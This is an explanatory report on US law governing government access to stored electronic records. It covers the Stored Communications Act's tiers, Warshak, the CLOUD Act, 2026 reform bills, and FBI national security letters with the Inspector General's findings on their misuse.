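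The government doesn't have to notify the customer, but the provider usually may, unless a court has ordered it not to. Congress added session times, network addresses and payment details to the list in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Before then, the list was mainly for telephone companies.

In the treasurer's case, the subpoena would show when the account was opened, when somebody signed in, and whose card is charged for it. If the $10 a month is charged to the club's own debit card, that fact would help support an application for a court order or a warrant.

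The most disputed question about where this tier ends is whether it includes Internet Protocol (IP) addresses. An IP address is a number that identifies a device or network on the internet, and investigators can often use it to find the internet provider and then the household. The Justice Department's manual treats the address a customer uses for a particular session as a "temporarily assigned network address," which puts it in the subpoena tier. That reading is open to some question because the customer's internet provider assigned the address, not the storage company, but the statute doesn't specify who must have assigned it.

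Logs of where a customer went after signing in belong in the next tier, which requires a court order, under the highest military appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Allen* (2000). So investigators need a subpoena for a list of the treasurer's sign-ins and the IP address used for each, but a court order for a log of what the treasurer did after signing in. If they want both, they can use a single court order, which also covers anything a subpoena could get.

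Defendants have argued that IP addresses deserve constitutional protection like the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. The First Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Hood* (2019), partly because an IP address does not by itself convey a person's location. *Chatrie* may revive it, since the Supreme Court described IP addresses as one of the sources Google used to work out where phones had been. An address that points to a city is much less revealing than a location recorded every two minutes, so ordinary sign-in records will probably remain without constitutional protection. The case for denying protection is weaker for a long series of addresses that traces somebody from home to work to a clinic.

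### What needs a section 2703(d) order

The second tier covers all other non-content records, including most of the detailed usage data. For the storage account, these would include logs of each file's upload time, size and source device, and the email addresses of people with whom the treasurer shared a folder. A court would probably treat a file name such as "Real accounts 2025" as content because, like an email's subject line, it reveals something about what is inside.

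To get an order, the prosecutor must put facts before a judge. A federal court in Kansas held in *United States v. Kennedy* (2000) that stating that such facts exist is not enough. The House report on the 1994 amendments said the higher standard was meant to prevent "fishing expeditions." In practice the standard isn't especially demanding. The Justice Department's manual says a short summary of the case and how the records would help should satisfy it.

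In the treasurer's case, the prosecutor might explain that $40,000 is missing, that the club's card pays for the storage account, and that somebody signed in from the treasurer's home within an hour of each suspicious transfer. The upload logs could show whether the treasurer changed a file each time money moved. This explanation would probably be enough for an order, even though nobody yet knows what the files contain.

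An order is available only for an ongoing criminal investigation. A civil agency that is only considering a fine therefore can't get one, however good its evidence, and it can't get a search warrant either. It can subpoena the subscriber list from a provider that the SCA covers, but it usually can't compel the detailed logs unless the customer consents. It can still subpoena the customer or refer the case to prosecutors.

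Some records in this tier, such as the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*, now need a warrant anyway, whatever the Act says.

### Content, and the end of the 180-day rule

The SCA's text protects content less than current practice does. It requires a warrant for a message that an ECS has held in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For an older message, or for content held by an RCS, the government can either get a warrant without notifying the customer, or use a subpoena or section 2703(d) order and notify the customer beforehand. It can delay that notice for 90 days at a time if notice would, for example, endanger somebody or lead a suspect to destroy evidence.

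In 1986 storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so a message that had sat on a provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. The rule makes little sense for accounts in which people keep everything. It also didn't give stored files the 180 days of stronger protection that it gave messages. Read literally, the Act would let the detective use a subpoena with notice to obtain the treasurer's ledger the same day the treasurer uploaded it, because the storage company is a remote computing service (RCS).

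The Justice Department interpreted the Act to mean that an unopened email was in electronic storage, so investigators needed a warrant to obtain it. In its view, once the recipient had read the email and left it on the server, the provider became an RCS for that message, and investigators needed only a subpoena. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), holding that an opened message can still count as a backup copy in electronic storage. After that, the legal standard for obtaining the same email depended partly on where in the country investigators were working.

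The Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) changed practice. Steven Warshak ran a company that sold herbal supplements and enrolled customers in automatic repeat shipments, often without their knowledge. In October 2004 the government sent his internet provider, NuVox, a request to preserve all of his future emails. Warshak's software normally removed messages from NuVox's server when he downloaded them, so NuVox was making copies that would not otherwise have existed. In its manual, the Justice Department now warns agents not to use preservation letters this way.

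The government collected the saved emails with a subpoena in January 2005, then used a section 2703(d) order in May to get more. It obtained about 27,000 messages in total. The Act required notice, but Warshak did not receive it until May 2006.

The Sixth Circuit held that Warshak had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails and that the government should have obtained a warrant. The judges wrote that an email account "provides an account of its owner's life." They declared the SCA unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to get such emails without a warrant, as EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010) reported. But the court refused to reverse Warshak's convictions on this ground, because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute that appeared to permit what they did.

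*Warshak* binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Its influence spread because large providers began to insist on a warrant for content everywhere, and in 2013 the Justice Department made warrants its policy for email in criminal cases. *Chatrie* now gives the rule much firmer support, because the Supreme Court compared Location History to emails and documents, and that comparison would make little sense if the government could get emails and documents with a subpoena. But the case was about location data, so the Court has still not struck down the SCA's content rules.

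A small provider without a specialist lawyer may still read the statute's old text, see that a subpoena is enough for a year-old file, and comply. The RCS provisions also protect content only if the provider holds it solely to supply storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services, a condition many customers would fail to notice. A company whose terms let it scan customers' files to choose advertisements may therefore fall outside these provisions, and its customers would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

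Police should get a warrant for the treasurer's ledger. They would likely have probable cause if the club's bookkeeper told them that the treasurer once opened a second set of accounts from this storage folder by mistake during a meeting. The company usually can't tell which spreadsheet is the false one, so investigators often have it copy everything in the account, then search the copy for the items the warrant describes. Police may therefore end up holding the treasurer's medical letters and family photographs even though the warrant authorizes them to seize only financial records.

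### Contesting a demand

A provider can ask the court to quash or narrow a section 2703(d) order if it acts promptly and the records are "unusually voluminous" or compliance would otherwise impose an undue burden. If police had asked for a log of every action by every customer who shared an IP range with the treasurer, the company could have objected on this ground. Customers cannot make a similar motion under this provision, and they may not know about the order.

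The Act also gives providers less reason to fight a demand. The government must usually reimburse their reasonable costs of finding and copying the data, and section 2703(e) bars lawsuits against a provider for complying with a court order, warrant or subpoena. But a company that discloses too much can be sued in civil court for violating section 2702. It makes sense for most companies to check that a demand asks only for what its tier allows, then comply.

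Google received an average of about 140 subpoenas a day in 2025. AI companies started with far fewer requests. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. As those figures suggest, one request can cover several customers, so counting requests understates the number of people affected. Total counts also don't show how often a provider narrowed a demand before answering it.

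The SCA gives a criminal defendant little help if the government violates it. Its remedies are mostly civil lawsuits, and it doesn't require courts to exclude evidence just because officials violated the statute to obtain it. To get evidence excluded, a defendant has to show a constitutional violation and then overcome the argument that the officers acted in good faith, as the defendant in Warshak had to.

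### When the customer is a business

Companies, universities and government agencies now keep their records with cloud firms. When they stored these themselves, an investigator who wanted an employee's email had to approach the employer, whose lawyers could object. Now the investigator can go to the cloud firm instead, and the employer may never know.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) advises prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself before going to its cloud provider, if that is practical and won't compromise the investigation. The provider may have no tool for extracting one employee's files, and may hold only encrypted data that the business alone can read. The business can find the relevant records more precisely, and its lawyers can raise claims such as attorney-client privilege before anyone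 reads the documents.

Someone working for the customer could delete the evidence, so the guidance suggests sending the cloud firm a preservation letter before contacting the customer. It also accepts that prosecutors should sometimes go straight to the cloud firm. They might do so when a small medical practice appears to exist mainly to defraud Medicare and has nobody trustworthy to approach, when disclosure would put a witness at risk, or when the customer's staff could not find and extract the records.

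This guidance is advice and creates no legal right. Prosecutors can still compel either party, and a business can't have evidence thrown out because prosecutors ignored the guidance. It is also addressed to criminal prosecutors, so an agency with its own subpoena power may never have adopted it.

### Records stored abroad

In 2013 federal prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for a customer's email. Microsoft refused to hand over the messages themselves because it stored them in Dublin, and in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that the Act did not cover data held abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended the Stored Communications Act to data held abroad, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

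Under the new section 2713, a provider must preserve and disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control," whether it keeps the data inside or outside the United States. Moving the treasurer's files to a data center in Frankfurt would not protect them if a company subject to American jurisdiction could still retrieve them. The CLOUD Act changed neither the standard the government must meet nor the process it must use, so the police still need a warrant for the files in Frankfurt. Daskal (2026) argues in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that people often mistake the law for a new surveillance power.

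An American warrant may order a provider to disclose data that foreign law forbids it to disclose. Section 2703(h) gives the provider 14 days to ask a court to quash or modify a demand for content if the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, and if disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge weighs factors including the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider might face and the importance of the evidence. While the motion is pending, the provider must save the data but generally doesn't have to produce it.

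A government can qualify only if it has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, and Daskal counts two, with the United Kingdom and Australia. Talks with Canada and the European Union have stalled. A provider worried about German privacy law therefore can't use the special motion and must rely on the general principle that courts should try to avoid conflicts with foreign law.

The agreements also help foreign governments obtain data from American providers. The SCA normally forbids these providers to give content to a foreign government, which must instead ask the Justice Department to obtain it through a slow diplomatic process. Under Britain's agreement, British police can send an order directly to the provider, but the order can't target Americans. Britain has also used its agreement to support a demand that Apple make encrypted data readable, according to Daskal, even though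 the CLOUD Act bars agreements from creating new duties to decrypt.

Europe now has its own law that applies regardless of where data is stored. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send a production order directly to a provider that offers services in the EU. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Like the Stored Communications Act, the regulation sets different requirements for different kinds of data. A prosecutor can order subscriber data, while an order for content generally requires a judge and a sufficiently serious offense.

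An American cloud firm can usually comply with a European order for subscriber data, because the SCA's ban on voluntarily disclosing non-content records covers only disclosure to American federal, state and local authorities. But without an agreement between the EU and the United States, the SCA forbids the firm to hand over content in response to a European order. The firm can object under the Regulation that complying would break another country's law, and a European court then decides whether the order stands.

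### The 2026 proposals

Congress has known about the flaws in the content rules for years. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for an Email Privacy Act that required a warrant for all content, but the bill died in the Senate. The Securities and Exchange Commission had objected to a warrant requirement because, as a civil enforcement agency, it cannot get warrants.

Representatives Suzan DelBene, a Democrat, and Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced a new version in May 2026, and Senators Mike Lee and Ron Wyden have an identical bill in the Senate, according to *Bipartisan Bill Would Protect Archived Emails from Warrantless Searches* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The *Email Privacy Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would delete the 180-day rule and the RCS provisions that allow subpoenas for content. It would also state that a provider may notify the customer of a demand unless a court has forbidden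 it.

For large providers and criminal investigators, this would mostly write existing practice into law. It would matter more to small providers that follow the statute's wording, and it would make clear that civil agencies cannot subpoena a customer's files from a cloud firm. The two tiers for non-content records would remain, but the bill would widen the lower one by allowing civil discovery subpoenas for subscriber data, contrary to the *Netscape* ruling.

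*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) also calls for a single warrant rule for content, but proposes additions that the bill lacks. One would require courts to suppress evidence obtained through certain violations of the statute, which would have helped defendants in Warshak's position. Another would define "processing services," a term that the Act has left undefined since 1986 and that now has to cover far more than time-sharing.

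A much broader House bill from Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert would require a warrant for nearly all personal data held by third parties, including the metadata that cloud companies keep. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* describes the bill as a direct challenge to the third-party doctrine. The bill would effectively abolish the subpoena and section 2703(d) tiers. In the treasurer's case, police would need probable cause to learn who pays for the account, one of the facts they used to build their case. Many investigations start with such a record, so this change would hinder them far more than a warrant rule for content would.

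Two other proposals would give business customers more control. Daskal would write into law the Justice Department's advice to approach the customer first. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) covers cases where a court has forbidden the cloud firm to tell its customer. The customer could appoint an independent "data proxy" in advance, and the firm could ask the court for permission to notify the proxy, who would keep the secret while asserting the customer's rights. A law firm with privileged files in the cloud would benefit greatly, but a small customer like the sailing club's treasurer, on a $10 plan, is unlikely to have appointed a proxy.

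## What can the FBI obtain with a national security letter?

A section 2703(d) order requires a criminal investigation, and many spying and terrorism inquiries never become one. In those inquiries, the FBI can use a national security letter (NSL), which doesn't need a judge's approval. With an NSL, the FBI can obtain only the records listed in an NSL statute, and the list for communication companies is short.

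### The five statutes

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 at first allowed, but did not require, banks to give customer records to the FBI in intelligence cases. Some banks refused, especially where state law forbade disclosure. In 1986 Congress required banks to comply and gave the FBI a similar power to demand records from telephone and other communication companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*.

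Agents could do little with the power to demand bank records until they knew where a suspect banked. The FBI told Congress that finding out could require canvassing every bank in an area or monitoring the suspect's mail, so in the mid-1990s Congress let it ask credit bureaus where a suspect had accounts. Congress also allowed letters for the financial records of government employees with security clearances, after the FBI caught the CIA officer Aldrich Ames selling secrets to Moscow. These employees must consent as a condition of clearance. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added the fifth statute, which covers full credit files.

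| Recipient | Statute | Who may issue the letter | Records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication companies | 18 U.S.C. 2709 | FBI | Name, address, length of service, toll billing records | Investigations to protect against international terrorism or spying |
| Banks and other financial institutions | 12 U.S.C. 3414 | FBI | A customer's financial records | Foreign counterintelligence, to protect against international terrorism or spying |
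| Credit bureaus | 15 U.S.C. 1681u | FBI | Name, addresses, employers, and the institutions where the person has accounts | Investigations to protect against international terrorism or spying |
| Credit bureaus | 15 U.S.C. 1681v | Any government agency that investigates or analyzes international terrorism | The full credit report and the rest of the file | International terrorism only |
| Banks, credit bureaus and travel agencies | 50 U.S.C. 3162 | Agencies whose employees have access to classified material | Financial information about an employee who has consented | Law enforcement and counterintelligence inquiries, security decisions |

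The last of these is probably rare, since the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) does not list it among the commonly used types.

National security letters to banks can be the most revealing. The Congressional Research Service recounts a counterterrorism case in which the FBI used them to get the account records of convenience store owners it suspected of sending money to Al Qaeda affiliates. The records showed that the owners had sent millions of dollars to two people.

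### How the Patriot Act lowered the standard

Suppose FBI agents in Denver suspect that a satellite engineer is passing designs to a foreign intelligence service. The engineer's phone records show eleven calls to one number. The agents want to know whose number it is and whom that person calls.

Before 2001, the FBI could get the call records of someone a suspect had phoned only if it had specific and articulable facts giving reason to believe that this person was a foreign power or its agent. Eleven calls from the suspect would probably not have been enough, since the number might belong to a relative or a dentist. To get only the subscriber's name, address and length of service, the FBI needed less: facts suggesting that somebody had used the phone to communicate with a spy, a terrorist or a foreign agent. Both tests appear in the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

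A section 2703(d) order also requires specific and articulable facts, but the old NSL test for call records required facts linking the customer to a foreign power.

The Patriot Act replaced both tests with relevance to an authorized investigation. The eleven calls would now justify a letter for the second person's call records, and those records might justify further letters about the people in them. The act, passed in 2001, also let the head of a field office, called a Special Agent in Charge, sign letters, so the Denver agents no longer need a signature from a senior official at FBI headquarters in Washington. It made the same changes to the FBI's bank and credit bureau powers.

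The main argument for the lower standard is that investigators often need the records to find out who is working for a foreign power. In one terrorism case, a suspect's phone records led the FBI to a group of people living nearby, and the FBI opened investigations to see whether they formed a terrorist cell. But the case also shows how broadly relevance can be interpreted, because anyone in frequent contact with a suspect may come under investigation. The Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the FBI had repeatedly broken even the looser rules.

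### Section 2709, part by part

Section 2709, the statute for communication companies, requires an FBI official to certify to the company in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation "to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities." An ordinary fraud or drug case doesn't qualify, even if it is serious. The certifying official may be the FBI Director, a headquarters official ranked Deputy Assistant Director or higher, or a Special Agent in Charge whom the Director has designated.

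The FBI may not investigate a United States person, broadly a citizen or permanent resident, solely on the basis of activities that the First Amendment protects. It couldn't use a letter to investigate the engineer just for writing articles praising a foreign government. It could if the engineer had also copied restricted files, because protected speech can be part of the reason for an investigation. This limit applies to the investigation, so it does not directly protect a United States person whose records turn up in an investigation of somebody else.

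The official can request a customer's name, address, length of service, and "local and long distance toll billing records." Most people no longer pay by the call, but in 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted the last phrase to cover any call record that a company could use for billing, whether or not it does. It compared the wording to "running shoes," which may mean shoes suitable for running even if the owner only walks. The FBI can therefore use a letter to obtain a log of numbers, times and durations for a customer on a flat monthly plan.

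For internet accounts, section 2709 lists fewer kinds of records than a prosecutor can obtain with an ordinary subpoena under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Even for a minor theft, a prosecutor can subpoena a customer's session times, temporary network addresses and credit card number, none of which is among the four items in section 2709.

Since 2015 the FBI has also had to base each request on a term that specifically identifies a person, entity, telephone number or account. Congress added this rule in the USA FREEDOM Act, after leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' call records in bulk under a different law. The Denver agents can ask a phone company about the number that the engineer called, but not for the records of everybody in Denver who called abroad in May.

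The FBI may share the records with another federal agency only if they are clearly relevant to that agency's work. It must report to congressional committees twice a year on all its requests under the section.

### The dispute over transactional records

Subsection (a) of section 2709 requires a provider to comply with requests for subscriber information, toll billing records or "electronic communication transactional records." Subsection (b), which lists what the FBI may request, doesn't mention transactional records, and the chapter doesn't define the term. The term can include browsing histories and email headers, which show who wrote to whom and when, according to The Intercept's *FBI Kept Demanding Email Records Despite DOJ Saying It Needed a Warrant* (2016).

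In the original 1986 statute, subsection (b) let the FBI request whatever subsection (a) described. The mismatch between them dates from 1993, when Congress rewrote (b) as a list of specific items that left out transactional records but did not change (a).

In 2007 the FBI's general counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies normally treat as binding, whether the list was complete. The FBI argued that "subscriber information" in subsection (a) should cover anything a company keeps that identifies the customer, such as a date of birth or Social Security number. The office rejected this argument in *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008). It reasoned that subsection (a) requires companies to answer only requests made under (b), and that nothing in (b) suggests the four items are just examples. The SCA also generally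 forbids providers to give customer records to the government, so lawyers should not read extra exceptions into it. The House committee behind the 1993 change had called the NSL "an extraordinary device" and disapproved of new uses for it.

In a footnote, the office read the remaining phrase, "electronic communication transactional records", as extending the FBI's power to services other than ordinary telephone service, but only for information parallel to subscriber details and toll records. Which records count as parallel is open to some argument. A list of the addresses a customer emailed, with dates and times, closely resembles a phone bill. Obtaining a browsing history is much harder to justify on this ground because it can reveal what a person has been reading.

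The Intercept reported that the FBI kept asking for email records after the opinion. The article's headline uses the word "warrant", which overstates what the FBI would otherwise need, because investigators in a criminal case can generally get such records with a section 2703(d) order.

FBI Director James Comey made changing the statute one of his top legislative priorities for 2016, and three proposals were before the Senate that June. One, whose text is reprinted in The Intercept's *New Intelligence Bill Gives FBI More Secret Surveillance Power* (2016), would have added transactional records to subsection (b) without defining them. Senator John Cornyn offered another as an amendment to an email privacy bill (Edwards, *Sen. John Cornyn Seeks to Authorize FBI to Access Electronic Records*, 2016).

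Senator John McCain's version, printed in the Congressional Record (2016), listed login history, means of payment, IP addresses and session times, most of which a subpoena can already obtain. It also listed "communication addressing, routing, or transmission information," which usually requires a court order in a criminal case. It excluded cell tower information. On June 22, ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, the amendment received 58 votes to 38, two short of the 60 it needed.

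Supporters described the change as correcting a typo. Opponents replied in a letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, that it would greatly expand what the FBI could learn about people's online activities without going to court. The omission was probably intentional, because the 1993 committee deliberately replaced a general term with specific ones and rejected a separate FBI proposal as too broad. However, the stray phrase in subsection (a) is some evidence of a typo.

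The odd gap between NSLs and ordinary subpoenas gives the FBI a better argument. Congress could close that gap by copying the SCA's list of basic subscriber information into section 2709. McCain's amendment went well beyond this. A critic pointed out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate rejects controversial FBI surveillance measure* that the FBI could already get the same records, so the amendment would only let it avoid judicial approval. That objection has weakened since 2020, when the foreign intelligence court's broad power to order such records expired for most new investigations.

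Congress did not change the four items in subsection (b). ODNI still describes section 2709 as covering "other electronic communication transactional records," however, so a company that relies on ODNI's public summary may hand over more than the Office of Legal Counsel thinks the law allows.

### One letter, from draft to court

The agents in Denver first draft a letter that names the number the engineer called. They can't phone the company beforehand to ask whether a particular person is a customer or whether the number has a subscriber. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a "yes" would disclose customer information. The company may confirm only that the number is one of its own.

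A lawyer in the field office then reviews the draft and should check that there is an authorized investigation, that the number is relevant to it, and that the records requested are all on the statute's list. The lawyer works for the Special Agent in Charge, who may have approved the investigation and will sign the letter, and this weakens the review. The Inspector General found that some lawyers were reluctant to question an investigation their boss had already approved.

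The Special Agent in Charge signs the certificate, and the FBI serves the letter on the phone company. If the official also certifies that disclosure may cause certain kinds of harm, the company must keep the demand secret. The company doesn't receive the evidence against the engineer, so it can check the letter's form but has little basis for judging whether the records are relevant.

The company looks up the subscriber's name, address and start date, then collects the call records. If these are scattered through a switching center's logs of every call, the company has to extract the relevant ones. It doesn't have to create records it wouldn't otherwise keep, or carry out an unduly costly search. The Office of Legal Counsel gave some weight to cost because the government doesn't have to reimburse companies for answering these letters, whereas it usually has to for other demands under the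 SCA.

If the letter also asks for the subscriber's date of birth, the company should leave it out. The office declined to decide whether the FBI must delete extra information that a company sends by mistake, so the FBI may end up keeping it.

A company that objects can petition a federal court where it does business. Under 18 U.S.C. 3511, which FindLaw reproduces, the judge may modify or set aside a request if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful." A judge would almost certainly uphold Denver's request for one person's call records but might strike out a demand for that person's browsing history. The company can also refuse and wait for the Attorney General to ask a court to enforce the letter, as with an administrative subpoena.

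Congress added these procedures in 2006. Two years earlier, in *Doe v. Ashcroft*, a federal judge in New York had found that section 2709 and the FBI's practices left the letters "effectively immune from any judicial process."

The procedure still favors the government. The judge must close hearings and seal papers as needed to keep the request secret, and must review the government's evidence without the company present if the government asks. The company may therefore have to argue that the records are irrelevant without knowing why the FBI wants them. Section 3511 gives the letter's recipient the right to petition. The subscriber gets no notice under section 2709 and will probably never learn of the letter.

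### Does section 2709 reach a firm that only stores or processes data?

Section 2709 clearly covers phone companies and email providers. It is much less clear whether it covers a firm that only rents out storage or processing, which the SCA classes as a remote computing service (RCS).

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department in comments that the FBI can use an NSL to compel an RCS provider to disclose subscriber information. CDT (2024) was objecting to a proposed rule that would have made cloud firms report certain foreign customers, and it mentioned NSLs as one lawful alternative. The concession is notable because CDT usually argues for narrower surveillance powers. But CDT made it in a single sentence, cited no authority for it, and didn't need it for its argument against the rule.

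The text, however, supports a narrower reading. Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and does not mention remote computing services. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Congress names both kinds of service when it means both. The ban on volunteering customer records covers a provider of "remote computing service or electronic communication service," and the provisions on court-ordered secrecy and on data stored abroad also name both. The Office of Legal Counsel's refusal to infer extra exceptions to the ban on disclosure also supports the narrower reading, although the office was considering types of records, not types of firms.

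The clause on libraries also suggests that Congress had the wiretap law's definition of an electronic communication service in mind for all of section 2709. Under that clause, a library that gives its patrons internet access counts as a communication provider only if it provides a service that meets the definition. The government could reply that libraries would have needed no special clause if the definition already settled who was covered. That is a fair point, but Congress may have added the clause just to reassure librarians.

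A firm that provides only storage or processing seems to fall outside section 2709. But many large cloud companies also run email or messaging services, and the FBI could argue that such a company is a communication provider and must produce any listed record it holds. The company could answer that courts classify each service separately under the SCA, so section 2709 does not cover the records of a customer who only rents servers. A small firm that rents out processors and has no messaging product would have the strongest case for refusing.

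Few firms have much reason to take the question to court. The SCA gives providers a complete defense to lawsuits if they relied in good faith on a statutory authorization, so complying with a letter of doubtful legality is usually safer and cheaper than challenging it.

Even a valid letter would get the FBI little more than a cloud customer's name, address and length of service. The FBI might argue that an hourly log of processor use is a billing record, but the Office of Legal Counsel's definition concerns individual calls, and a computing job has no caller or number dialed. The FBI would also need to start with a particular customer or account, so it couldn't demand a list of everybody who rented more than a certain amount of computing power. To see what a known customer paid, it could send a separate letter to the customer's bank.

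### How many letters the FBI sends

Each year, ODNI publishes the number of letters and the number of requests for information they contain. If the FBI sends one provider a letter about three email addresses, ODNI counts one letter and three requests. The figures for 2022 come from an earlier edition of ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*.

| Year | Letters | Requests for information | Requests per letter |
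|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,941 | 32,617 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 | 3.3 |

The number of letters fell by 18 percent in 2025 and the number of requests by 22 percent. ODNI doesn't explain the drop, but it warns generally that priorities, world events and technology all affect the numbers. Google alone received far more subpoenas that year than the FBI sent letters.

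Neither total shows how many people the FBI investigated. If the engineer in Denver had two phones, an email account and a bank account, the FBI would make at least four requests to cover them. The number of people and organizations is therefore much smaller than the number of requests. But a single request for call records can expose the phone numbers of hundreds of people the customer called. ODNI's totals also combine all the NSL statutes, so they don't show how many letters went to communication companies, or whether any went to firms that only store or process data.

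## What did the Justice Department's Inspector General find about national security letters?

The Justice Department's Inspector General found that, in the early 2000s, the twice-yearly reports to Congress on national security letters (NSLs) contained the wrong totals and many of the letters broke the rules. Congress had ordered the Inspector General to examine the FBI's use of the letters when it renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006. The Inspector General runs a watchdog office inside the department that can read classified files and question agents but leaves discipline to the FBI.

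Congress required two reviews. The Inspector General's office then carried out two more, because practices uncovered by the first needed a separate investigation and the resulting reforms needed checking.

### Requests the FBI could not count

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) covers 2003 to 2005. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 39,000 in 2003, after the Patriot Act had loosened the rules. About 73 percent of the requests from 2003 to 2005 came from counterterrorism investigations, and the great majority sought telephone or email records. The table adds 2006, which the office covered in its second report, *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008).

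| Year | Requests for information | Share from investigations of U.S. persons |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 8,500 | not reported |
| 2003 | 39,346 | 39% |
| 2004 | 56,507 | 51% |
| 2005 | 47,221 | 53% |
| 2006 | 49,425 | 57% |

The percentages cover only the requests for which the FBI told Congress whether it was investigating a U.S. person, which were about 52,000 of the 143,000 requests from 2003 to 2005. The jump in 2004 came from one investigation, in which the FBI sent nine letters to find out who held 11,100 telephone numbers. Without those letters, the total rose moderately every year. The FBI made fewer requests in 2025 than in any year from 2003 to 2006.

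The true totals were higher than those in the table. When the Inspector General's staff compared the FBI's tracking database with paper case files in four field offices, they found 17 percent more letters and 22 percent more requests in the files. FBI staff copied the details into the database by hand. If they left the number of requests blank, the software recorded zero. If they entered a letter late, it did not appear in that half-year's report to Congress or in any later one. Late entry alone left nearly 4,600 requests unreported. The database also malfunctioned and lost an unknown amount of data.

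For some kinds of request, the database listed the person under investigation as a non-U.S. person by default. In 12 percent of the files, it listed a subject as a non-U.S. person even though agents had identified or presumed them to be a U.S. person in their memorandum. Each of these errors made the FBI's scrutiny of Americans look smaller than it was.

In its first annual public report, issued in April 2006, the Justice Department counted 9,254 national security letter requests for 2005. That was about a fifth of the Inspector General's total, because the law did not require the department to count requests about foreigners or requests for subscriber details.

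### Errors in the case files

For the 2007 report, investigators interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and visited the field offices in New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco. They read 77 case files, some of which filled 20 or 30 boxes, and checked the 293 letters in them against the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own policy.

FBI employees had to report any possible violation to headquarters lawyers within 14 days. The lawyers then decided whether to tell the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body that informs the president of unlawful intelligence activity. Over three years, the whole FBI had reported 26 possible violations involving NSLs. The investigators found 22 more unreported possible violations in the 77 files they reviewed. Seventeen of the files, or 22 percent, contained at least one of these.

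The investigators did not choose the files at random, and all four offices were among the heaviest users of the letters, so the 22 percent figure may not hold for the whole FBI. But Glenn Fine, then the Inspector General, told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2007) that he had no reason to think these offices were worse than others.

Many of the mistakes were clerical. Agents mistyped telephone numbers, or asked about numbers they wrongly believed belonged to a suspect. If the Denver agents investigating the satellite engineer had mistyped one digit of the number the engineer called, they would have received a stranger's call records. Some letters cited one credit-reporting statute but contained the certification for another. In four cases, the letter asked for a different kind of credit record from the one a supervisor had approved.

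Ten of the 22 violations began when a company sent records for the wrong telephone number, for a longer period than the letter specified, or of a more revealing kind than it requested. For example, a credit bureau sent a person's full credit report instead of a list of the person's banks. In cases the FBI had reported itself, companies had sent voice messages, the text of emails, and images, which the FBI may not obtain with an NSL. A lawful letter can therefore lead to unlawful collection unless an agent compares the response with the request and sets the excess aside. The investigators found that agents did not consistently do this.

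The most serious errors in the files were requests that no statute allowed. In a counterintelligence case, the FBI twice demanded full credit reports, which it may obtain with a national security letter only when investigating international terrorism. In another case, agents were investigating whether someone connected with a North Carolina university had taken part in the July 2005 London bombings. They sent the university a national security letter under the statute for communication companies, asking for admission applications, housing information and campus health records. The university refused. The FBI then served a grand jury subpoena, which it had already been preparing, and got the records.

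The university could tell that something was wrong because health records are clearly different from telephone billing records. Recipients usually can't detect other defects. For example, one letter in the sample went out 22 days after the investigation's authorization had lapsed.

The 2007 report also describes letters issued without a proper investigation. The FBI keeps "control files" to store information that may never justify opening an investigation. A headquarters unit issued about 300 letters from one of these files for a classified project, after some field offices had questioned whether there were enough grounds to open investigations. The head of another unit, which issued at least six letters in the same way, told the Inspector General that the practice met the "spirit" of the guidelines but conceded that it did not meet the letter of the law.

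Missing paperwork was even more common than these violations. In 60 percent of the files, the FBI had broken at least one of its own rules for approving letters. About a third of the approval memoranda lacked required information, such as the type of records sought or the reason for wanting them.

Mistakes had lasting effects because the FBI kept the records it obtained with NSLs. It had no rule requiring agents to delete them, even if an investigation cleared the person, and it loaded many of them into a data warehouse that nearly 12,000 people could search. The Inspector General identified only 13 letters in its sample that sought records about someone other than the subject of the investigation. However, agents did not consistently note whether the person in the letter was the subject, and the FBI could not estimate how often it sought records about other people.

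### The FBI checks its own work

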